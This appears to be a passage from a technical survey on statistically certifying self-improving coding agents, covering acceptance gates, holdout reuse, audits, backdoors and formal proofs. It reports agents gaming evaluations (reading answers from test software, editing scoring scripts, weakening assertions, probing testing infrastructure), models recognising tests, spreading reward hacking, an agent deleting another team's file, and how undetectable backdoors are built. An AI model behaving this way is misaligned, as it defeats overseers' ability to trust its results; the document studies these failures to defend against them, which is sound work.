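If each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence, the gate will eventually stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests in which no result can be more than *C* times as likely under the truth as under a suitable reference case with no improvement. The chance of accepting on attempt *k* is then at most C × α_k, even for an excellent candidate. Adding these up gives

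> expected number of acceptances, over an endless sequence ≤ C × δ

The number on the right is finite, so with probability 1 there is a last acceptance.

The bound is too loose to predict when progress will stop, because with 512 observations per test, *C* can be as high as 2^512, a 155-digit number. In practice, progress slows much sooner. In the simulations, a change worth 0.10 had about a 1% chance of passing the test at the significance level set for the fortieth attempt.

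The theorem assumes a limit on the evidence per test, so developers can avoid its conclusion if they can make each test slightly larger than the last. Under the Hoeffding formula, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Developers can't reset the budget when it gets low without weakening the guarantee, because two budgets of 5% allow a total error probability of up to 10%, and an agent with an unlimited supply of new budgets has no lifetime guarantee.

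### A gate inside a larger agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, by Biswa Sengupta of JPMorgan Chase, builds a gate of this kind into SEA, an architecture for coding agents. SEA keeps the language model fixed. It adjusts how often it gives the model each of several written strategies, and it can edit prompts, step limits and other parts of the harness. One of the five controllers that manage these changes tests harness edits with a method based on Statistical Gödel Machines.

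SEA divides the budget differently:

> δ_k = δ / [3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²]

This uses about 61% of the budget on the first attempt but leaves about six times as much for the thousandth as the k(k + 1) rule does. Sengupta notes that replacing the constant 3.39 with 2, an "obvious choice", would use 1.69 times the intended budget and silently invalidate the guarantee.

The harness gate also tries to allow for changes that an edit causes in the agent's tasks, using the sensitivity condition from performative prediction. It accepts an edit if

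> lower bound on the gain − s × distance between the two versions' scores ≥ −tolerance

where *s* is the assumed sensitivity and the distance is the Wasserstein distance. A tolerance above zero would let small losses through and so reopen the door to bio-creep. The correction can also be too strong. The distance between two sets of scores is always at least the difference between their averages, so if *s* is 1 or more, the left side can't be positive, however good the edit is.

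Sengupta doesn't claim that the combined system is safe. The individual statistical tools have proofs, but whether they still control errors when the agent proposes its own edits and changes its own data remains a conjecture. Wu and colleagues' theorem already covers an agent that uses past results to choose its candidates. The shift in tasks is harder to address because the correction needs a reliable limit on *s*, and in SEA *s* is a setting that developers choose.

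The reported results provide little evidence about the gate. On 52 software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, GPT-5.5 resolved 29 with SEA's algorithms switched off and 34 with the full suite. The full suite left out the harness gate because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other controllers together. In a separate run with only the gate, the agent resolved 36 issues, the highest score, but the gate had accepted no edits. Sengupta therefore treats the 36 as a lucky run of the unmodified agent. If that is right, chance can change the result by seven issues, which is more than the five-issue gain attributed to the full suite.

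### Repairing failures without breaking successes

The gates so far look only at the overall score. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate the tasks that the incumbent fails from those it already handles. Let *Z* be the share it fails, *L* the amount that a candidate adds to the overall success rate by doing better on those tasks, and *D* the average size of the change, up or down, in its success rate on the others. In the worst case every change on the other tasks is a loss, so

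> overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

Their Two-Gate rule accepts a candidate only if the estimate of *L* is at least τ, the estimate of *D* is at most *d*, and τ is larger than (1 − Z) × d plus an allowance for measurement error. (This is a different rule from the one with two gates that Wang and colleagues based on their theorem about reachable families.)

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and *d* is two percentage points, the rule subtracts a possible loss of 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 points. A candidate that repairs a quarter of the failures adds five points, leaving a guaranteed gain of 3.4 points before the allowance for error. With high probability, the guaranteed gains of successive updates add up, even though each update depends on those before it.

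The rule cannot approve any change, even one that breaks nothing, once an agent succeeds on more than about 98% of its tasks. Such an agent has less than two percentage points left to gain, while the rule still assumes a loss of nearly two points elsewhere. Measurement error lowers this limit. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which estimates the candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted. This rule can approve changes above the limit, but only with more precise measurements. In the worst case, the number of evaluations any reliable rule needs grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

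If the mix of tasks changes, the accumulated guaranteed gain falls by the total variation distance of each shift. Twenty updates with a guaranteed gain of one point each add up to 20 points. If the mix also shifts by two points after each update, the deduction is 40 points and no gain is guaranteed. When users change their requests in response to the new agent, the developers would need a limit on that shift before they install the update.

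A cautious validation rule can miss many improvements. In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, three methods proposed 288 changes to an agent's harness. In estimates from repeated runs on separate tasks, about a third of the changes added at least five points by repairing failures and changed the success rate on other tasks by at most 50 points on average. A validation rule with 48 tasks per setting approved two changes. Cai and colleagues tested one rejected change further and found, with 95% confidence, that it raised the success rate on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points.

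The target was very permissive. By the theory's formula, meeting it guarantees an overall gain only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of small validation sets than about the safety of the updates.

### Average gains and rare disasters

All these certificates concern averages. If a candidate fixes routine tasks that make up 3% of the total but breaks every permission check, which together make up another 2%, its success rate rises by one percentage point and it can pass. Wei and colleagues make the same point about groups of tasks, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

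Rarer failures barely change the average. A patch that causes one disaster in 10,000 tasks lowers it by a hundredth of a point, which a small improvement elsewhere can easily offset. The developers could count a disaster as 1,000 ordinary failures, but the scores would then range about 1,000 times as widely, and the Hoeffding test would need about a million times as many pairs to detect the same gain. They could instead test for disasters separately, but every candidate would then need the large samples required to detect rare failures.

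The gate also doesn't test whether the agent can keep improving. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update is a real improvement but leaves the agent unable to produce another that qualifies. The developers could measure that ability directly by letting each candidate write and test its own patches, but each observation would then require a whole round of self-improvement.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

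The theorem does not hold if the agent can edit the scores, choose the test tasks after seeing them or restore error budget it has already used. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to the test data, the code for the test and the record of the error budget used in a protected layer that no candidate can change. A Gödel machine can rewrite even its proof searcher if it first proves that the change is useful, but under a statistical gate, changing the verifier requires a separate argument from outside the system.

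Audits cited in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) support this precaution. In these audits, self-improving agents weakened test assertions, suppressed error codes and edited scoring scripts they had write access to. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that an agent should also have no control over its permissions or audit logs.

In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment on SWE-bench Lite, a harness that evolved one module at a time, with a check on each edit, solved 16 of 40 held-out problems. A harness rewritten without restrictions solved 17 but used nearly ten times as many tokens per problem. With a stronger model and no further changes to either harness, the first solved 15 and the second solved 12. The checks seem to have reduced waste, although the two methods also differed in how much they could edit at once.

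Those checks used only eight validation problems and had no error guarantee. Under the k(k + 1) budget, an exact test on eight problems could accept a candidate only in the first three attempts, even if the candidate solved all eight and the incumbent solved none.

A protected evaluator can still be wrong. If the error rate it measures for each version may be off by as much as η, Wei and colleagues require the measured gain to exceed the usual statistical margin by another 2η. For example, if the evaluator may be off by one percentage point, the measured gain must exceed two points before the developers can conclude that the candidate is better, however many tasks they run. Write protection also doesn't prevent an agent from finding patches that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

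## Generators that are selected by the test or respond to it

All the guarantees so far assume that the generator is not a response to the test. That assumption can fail in three ways, each harder to repair than the one before:

- **Selection on a reused test.** Developers pick a candidate because it did well on the same tasks they use to certify it. The binomial bound needs a generator that was fixed before anyone drew the tasks. New tasks solve the problem.
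- **Training towards the judge.** Training rewards high scores, and the generator learns what the error judge misses. The bound assumes that the judge's known miss rate still applies, and for this generator it doesn't. New tasks don't help.
- **Recognising the test.** The generator can tell a test from real work and behaves differently in the two. Even new tasks and a perfect judge then give the wrong answer, because the runs in the test no longer represent the runs in use.

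### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of its own software, all with the same true error rate *p*, and the developers run every version on one set of *n* = 1,000 tasks. Some versions will make fewer errors by luck. If they fail independently, the error counts roughly follow a bell curve, and the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations from the mean. The winner therefore looks better than it is by about

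> 3.24 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a true error rate of 10%, this is about three percentage points. The bell curve is a poor approximation when errors are rare, so these figures use the binomial distribution:

| True error rate of every version | Errors made by the best (median) | Exact 95% bound for the best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 449 | 47.5% |
| 10% | 71 | 8.6% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.63% |

Every bound in the last column is false. In the bottom row, the winner appears to make a fifth as many errors as it does, and the procedure, which should fail one time in twenty, fails almost every time. The effect is smaller when versions share a model, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, with a factor of 1.54 for ten candidates and 4.86 for a million.

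If the developers list all 1,000 versions in advance, they can correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of a false bound among the versions, as with the 50 prompts earlier. The bound for two errors then rises to 1.5%, and this bound holds. But a self-modifying agent usually writes its next version after seeing how the last one scored, so the developers can't list the versions in advance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that even a little feedback from a holdout set can make the accuracy measured on it badly misleading. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled every example by coin flip, and split the data into a training set and a holdout set. They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and let 500 of them vote on the label.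 The vote was right on over 63% of the holdout set, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data.

Each attribute that passed the check had a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. One such correlation is negligible, but 500 of them together shift the vote by about a third of a standard deviation, which explains why it was right 63% of the time. An agent that keeps every small patch that slightly raises its score on the same tasks accumulates chance gains in the same way.

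### A holdout set that survives reuse

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what each use of the holdout set reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers a question about a candidate's average score as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which it blurs with random noise, it reports the training average.
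3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget *B*.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a candidate hasn't overfitted, Thresholdout reveals only that the two averages agree. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, a property called differential privacy, and this prevents later candidates from being fitted to those examples. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size *n* of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than *n*². In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four percentage points of the true 50%.

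With the theorem's constants, the guarantee requires about 69 million holdout tasks to answer 1,000 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Using a new test set for each question would require 2.1 million tasks in total. The reusable set needs fewer tasks only when there are more than roughly 32,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings, so the evidence for the method at practical sizes is mostly empirical.

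Their other method, SparseValidate, seems a better fit for an acceptance gate. It returns only yes or no, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. With 1,000 attempts and at most ten acceptances, there are about 2.7 × 10^23 possible sequences of answers. The agent learns about the test tasks only through those answers, so it can't produce more than 1,000 candidates for each sequence. The bound for a finite class then applies, with ln|H| at about 61. By Hoeffding's inequality, 13,000 tasks are enough for 95% confidence that no accepted candidate's true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than five percentage points. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Blum and Hardt's method for machine-learning competition leaderboards relies on a similar count of possible sequences of answers.

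This large reduction depends on the agent seeing only the answers. Exact scores, error logs or the names of failed tasks would increase the number of possible histories. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs of a general limit: under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about *n*² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and adapts each question to earlier answers.

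### Learning what the judge misses

Reusable holdouts keep a generator from overfitting to particular tasks, but not to the judge. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong patches and raises no false alarms, and the generator is wrong 10% of the time. The judged error rate is 8%. After training against this judge, it falls to 2%. The generator may now be wrong only 2.5% of the time, or it may still be wrong 10% of the time but make mistakes that the judge catches only 20% of the time. Testing on new tasks with the same judge can't distinguish these cases, so the developers have to measure the judge's catch rate again on wrong patches from the new generator.

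Several studies in 2026 measured how often models pass a check without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. In each task, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Under the ordinary prompt, models found the string in 41.5% of runs, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing software, so they solved the task without cheating in 26.1% of runs. A binomial bound computed from the passes would overstate how often models solve the task, even though it would be correct for how often they find the string.

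Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't end it. Under the strictest prompt, which warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing infrastructure, so a judge that looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

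The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of models at five. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language-model monitor that read each run and flagged actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The monitor misses some cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds. A configuration mistake made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

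These results measure behaviour, and AISI's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Intent makes no difference to the error rate in a completed test, but it matters for predicting how a model will behave later, because a model that misread a rule may react very differently to a tighter check than one that hides its shortcuts.

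The rates also vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was using. The 0.8% rate is encouraging, but it isn't an upper bound for other kinds of task. Even if the scenarios were a random sample and a model had cheated in none of them, 25 scenarios would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 11.3% of scenarios lead it to cheat.

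Cheating can also spread through records that agents share. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

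An agent that keeps its past patches as examples could influence itself the way these teammates influenced one another. One cheat that gets past the gate would then raise the error rate of later patches, and a bound established before the cheat would no longer apply.

### Useful updates that cause harm elsewhere

An agent can develop new ways of failing without cheating. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a self-updating agent repeatedly keeps whatever worked on its current task. Success on that task is evidence that an update is useful, but not that it is safe to reuse in other settings.

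*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. Its agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, and health and financial records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first works through five ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, memory or tools after feedback. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it five tasks that test its safety. A copy that never updated itself takes the same tests. One of the updating agents wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked to, instead of by default.

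Across three models, the updated agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. The updated agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

The unchanged agent had zero failures because of how the tests were selected. The researchers started from tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then used an automatic search to rewrite them until the updated agent failed and the unchanged one didn't. Treating the 720 tests as a random sample would put the unchanged agent's failure rate below 0.42%. Across every version of a test that the search tried, the unchanged agents failed 833 of 3,435, or 24%, and the updated agents failed 1,105, or 32%. The eight-point difference is a fairer summary of the harm, although these tests also came from a search for failures. Das and colleagues say that the failures they found may not be representative.

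The higher completion rate is more troubling for developers of a coding agent, because most of these updates would have passed an acceptance gate that measured only completed tasks.

### Telling a test from real work

A generator that recognises tests could pass any number of them and still fail in use. Since 2025, some developers have reported in their system cards, the safety reports published with new models, that a model remarked during a test that it seemed to be in one. The models in AISI's tests also acted on features of the test, for example by probing the evaluation software for the answer. Neither observation shows that a model does worse work when it believes a task is real. To measure that, researchers would have to compare its work on tasks it takes for tests with its work on matched tasks it takes for real requests. They also couldn't assume that a model would say when it had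 recognised a test, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

By the earlier rule for shifts, recognition could raise the error rate by as much as the total variation distance between the inputs in the test and those in use. "Inputs" here means everything that the model sees, including file names, dates and the state of the machine. The distance has a convenient interpretation: if the best possible detector, given an even mix of test tasks and real ones, identifies a fraction *a* of them correctly, then

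> distance = 2a − 1

Suppose *a* is 60%, little better than guessing. The distance is then 20 percentage points, which raises a bound of 0.30% from 1,000 correct patches to 20.3%. An ordinary shift would be very unlikely to produce this worst case, but a generator that responds to signs of a test could come much closer to it.

The same formula suggests a defence: make the tests indistinguishable from real work. If no detector can tell the two apart with better than 50% accuracy, the generator can't behave differently on the tests. The developers can train their own detector, but its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance between tests and real work, because the generator may be responding to a difference that their detector missed.

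### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a generator can respond to a signal that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret way to alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the model approves it.

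The method uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has two keys: a secret one that creates signatures and a public one that checks them. The company takes any trained model and treats part of each input as a message *w*, a requested answer *y* and a signature σ. The altered model works like this:

> if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), give the answer y
>
> otherwise, give the original model's answer

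Anyone with the secret key can sign an input and choose the output. Under the theorem, a tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs, but has only a feasible amount of computing time, can't tell the altered model from the original except with negligible probability. Finding an input on which they differ would mean forging a signature. Examples of signed inputs don't help in forging others. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography relies on it.

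A tester who reads the model's code may notice the signature checker but still cannot feasibly find an input that sets it off. For a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that a tester cannot detect even by inspecting all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees the secret alteration once can apply it to other inputs.

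A backdoored model can meet a true bound on its average error. A simpler backdoor from the same paper replaces the signature with 256 secret yes-or-no conditions on the input. An ordinary input meets all of them with probability 2^−256, or about 10^−77. So if the original model is wrong on 0.2% of ordinary inputs, the altered one is wrong on at most about 0.2% plus 10^−77, and a bound of 0.30% is true for both. Yet someone who knows the conditions can make a small change to any input and get a wrong answer every time. The bound is on the average error over the distribution *D*, which gives almost no weight to the altered inputs, so a larger test or a lower ε wouldn't help.

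The theorem is about classifiers, but a similar wrapper should work on a model that writes patches, with the signature hidden in a bug report. The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer, and doesn't show that ordinary training or self-modification would produce such a backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one common route can't produce it. If an attacker can influence training only through the labels on some of the examples, the training process has to learn the trigger from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger could run the same process and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both worked when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

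This helps developers who worry about poisoned training data, although they would still need examples of the trigger. It helps less with an agent that can write its own weights or choose the random numbers for its own training, because Kaneko's proof doesn't cover those cases.

### Judging a random sample afterwards

The best reply to all of this is to choose the sample after the agent has done its real work. The developers record every output, then pick a random sample and judge it carefully. The agent can't treat the sampled tasks differently, because nobody had chosen the sample when it did them.

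Suppose that the agent has produced *N* patches, of which an unknown number *K* are wrong, and the developers judge *n* of them. The chance that they find nothing wrong is

> C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

With 10,000 patches and a sample of 1,000, this probability falls below 5% once *K* reaches 29. After a clean audit, the developers can be 95% confident that at most 28 of the 10,000 patches (0.28%) are wrong. This bound is close to the 0.30% from a held-out test of the same size, but it needs far weaker assumptions, because the only randomness it relies on is the developers' choice of which patches to audit. The tasks don't have to come from a fixed distribution, and the errors don't have to be independent. The bound holds even if the agent changed many times while producing the patches or was trying to deceive its developers.

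The record must be complete, and the agent must be unable to change it or predict the sample. Current agents seem to leave usable records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

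The audit gives a bound on the share of wrong patches, which is little comfort if one is enough to do serious damage:

| Wrong patches among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 28 | 95% |

If only one of the 10,000 patches is bad, the developers would have to judge 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. By then the bad patch may have been running for months. The developers could hold back each batch until the audit is over, but later patches build on earlier ones. The agent would therefore have to work in a separate copy of its software, which might look like a test to the agent.

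A clean audit also provides no guarantee about patch 10,001, because the agent may have changed since the audit or may have encountered a trigger for the first time. To predict later outputs from earlier ones, the developers must again assume that the two are alike.

They can get a forward-looking guarantee of a different kind by auditing as they go. Before installing each patch, they judge it with a probability of 10%, using a random draw that the agent can't foresee, and they halt the agent at the first wrong patch they find. However the agent behaves, the average number of wrong patches installed before the halt is at most

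> (1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9

There is also a 95% chance that the number is no more than 28. This holds however many patches there are, and it suits self-modification better than a bound on an error rate because it remains true as the agent changes. But it requires that none of those nine or so patches can disable the audit, so the audit belongs in the same protected layer as the evaluator.

Both versions count only errors the judge can detect. If the judge catches 80% of wrong patches, the average number that get through rises from 9 to 11.5. If it never catches a certain kind of error, there is no limit on how many errors of that kind get through. For example, a file handler with a hidden signature check would pass any test the judge could run, and only someone who read the code might notice the check. Das and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they built a monitor to read their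 agents' reasoning. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

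## Comparing and combining error rates with proofs

Testing may never reveal the file handler's hidden signature check, but a proof can rule it out. If a signed request makes the handler open a file outside the project directory, a sound checker won't accept a proof that no request can do so, because that claim is false.

### What a proof adds

A proof covers every request within its specification, regardless of who wrote the code or why. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI provers to verify production cryptographic code. They point out that the AI's output can't compromise soundness, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof. A proof therefore doesn't need most of the assumptions behind an error rate. If the mix of tasks changes, or the model recognises a test, the agent may write fewer valid proofs, but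 the proofs already accepted remain valid.

A gate that requires proofs needs no error budget. Repeated attempts do no harm, because a sound checker rejects a false proof on the thousandth attempt as reliably as on the first. A proof also remains as valid after 100,000 requests as after one.

### How proved code can still fail

The most common problem is probably the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on the HumanEval benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when a function returns. For those programs, the verifier had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers are right in general.

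A postcondition can also be too weak. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition accepts any result that isn't negative, so code that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it. Their system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs on two sets of Rust problems failed hidden tests. Weak specifications, faults in the translation to Rust or faults in the tests could have caused these failures.

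The checker can be wrong too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of something false, and may have more. The post still treats Lean code as important evidence but advises readers to test AI-generated code before relying on it. Such bugs matter more for a self-modifying agent than for a mathematician, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts has more chances to trigger one.

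A proof also relies on a model of the machine and software that run the code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

Some requirements are left out of the specification, and no proof can cover them until someone writes them down. Lorica's *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed every test, and it would also have passed a proof against a specification that omitted storage. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

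### The probability of perfection

Because of these problems, developers can't be certain that a proved program has no faults, but they can try to estimate the probability. Reliability researchers call this the probability of perfection. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show how it relates to a failure rate. Suppose a file handler is fault-free with probability *p*, and that a faulty one would fail on each request with probability *q*. Then

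> Pr[no failure in N requests] = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^N ≥ p

If the developers know only that the handler fails on each request with probability ε, the chance of no failure is (1 − ε)^N. These are the results for an ε of 10^−4 and a *p* of 0.99:

| Requests | Failure rate of 10^−4 | Fault-free with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | at least 99% |
| 100 | 99.0% | at least 99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | at least 99% |
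| 10,000 | 36.8% | at least 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | at least 99% |

The failure rate gives the better guarantee up to about 100 requests. Over 100,000 requests, the handler with the known failure rate has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never failing. To match the 99%, the developers would have to reduce the failure rate to 10^−7, which takes about 30 million error-free tests to show.

Bertolino and Strigini give similar examples from engineering. A nuclear plant's protection system may face only 60 demands in 30 years, so a failure rate of 10^−3 gives it a 94% chance of never failing. A fleet of airliners makes 3.6 million flights in that time, so even a rate of 10^−7 gives it only a 70% chance. A 90% probability that the aircraft's software has no dangerous fault would raise that chance to at least 90%.

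We can't tell from a high *p* how badly the program would behave if it were faulty. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, for example, had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test could reveal a fault like that, so Bertolino and Strigini recommend realistic testing even for software that is probably perfect.

### Where the 99% could come from

Bertolino and Strigini think claims of perfection are plausible for very simple programs that engineers have checked with great effort, or for particular kinds of failure that a formal proof excludes. To estimate *p*, they would check how often similar proofs for similar programs had missed a defect. By the zero-error formula, 299 earlier programs with no faults would support a *p* of 0.99 with 95% confidence.

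So the case for trusting proofs also rests on an error rate, the share of proved programs that turn out to be faulty. This rate applies once per program instead of once per request, which is why about 300 good programs can take the place of 30 million good requests. But it is hard to judge whether all 299 programs are good, because a program counts as a success only if it has no fault at all, and an auditor usually knows only that nobody has found one yet. Vempaty and colleagues' results suggest that 0.99 would be far too high a figure for the fault-free share in their system. At most 88.5% and 85.2% of its verified programs were fault-free, if the hidden tests were right.

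Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes this share of a population from an assessor's confidence in one particular program. Failure-free use can raise the second. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, discuss a theory that combines such confidence with a record of successes to make cautious predictions. After *n* good requests, the chance that the next *N* are also good is

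> ( p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n + N) ) / ( p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n )

Nobody knows *q*, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the lowest chance of success. With *p* at 0.9 and 1,000 requests already handled correctly, the chance that the next 1,000 all succeed is at least 97.4%. An observer who started with no opinion about the failure rate would put that chance at only 50%. For the next 100,000 requests, the guarantee falls to 90.5%, so over a long run nearly all of the confidence comes from the original *p*. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run without failures may mean either that the program is fault-free or that the tests all succeed or fail together.

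All of this concerns one program, but the risk can build up over many. If an agent installs 1,000 patches and each has an independent 1% chance of being faulty despite its proof, the chance that all are sound is 0.99^1,000, or 0.004%. As with the shared axioms in Yudkowsky's argument, the risk doesn't build up this way if every patch has to meet the same specification, such as never opening a file outside the project directory. The developers can also examine one short specification much more closely than a new one for each patch.

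### How far proofs now reach

Recent results have greatly weakened the main argument against per-output proof, which was that it took too much expert work. VeriContest is a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications. When it came out in May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the solutions correct on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems.

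The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. The agents could revise a proof after each check, which the original test didn't allow. But when the researchers returned to the benchmark's own proof format and allowed Opus 5.5 up to ten tries, it proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

Older benchmarks show the same trend. DafnyBench takes existing programs, removes the hints that a verifier needs, and tests whether a model can restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single newer model. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

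Models can now verify real software too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs rule out memory errors for inputs of up to 64 MB and total about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports over 1,200 theorems about three codebases, produced with almost no human labour. It also reports real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

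Some proof tasks remain difficult. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks that each required convincing a formal verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average. However, the researchers kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, and newer models exist.

If proofs for an agent's patches cost as much as those in VeriContest, proving 1,000 patches would cost about $1,350. In the earlier example, certifying the generator again after each patch, with at most a 1% chance of a disaster, took 990 million judged patches. The comparison understates the cost of proof, because contest programs are short and come with specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how much of their success will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

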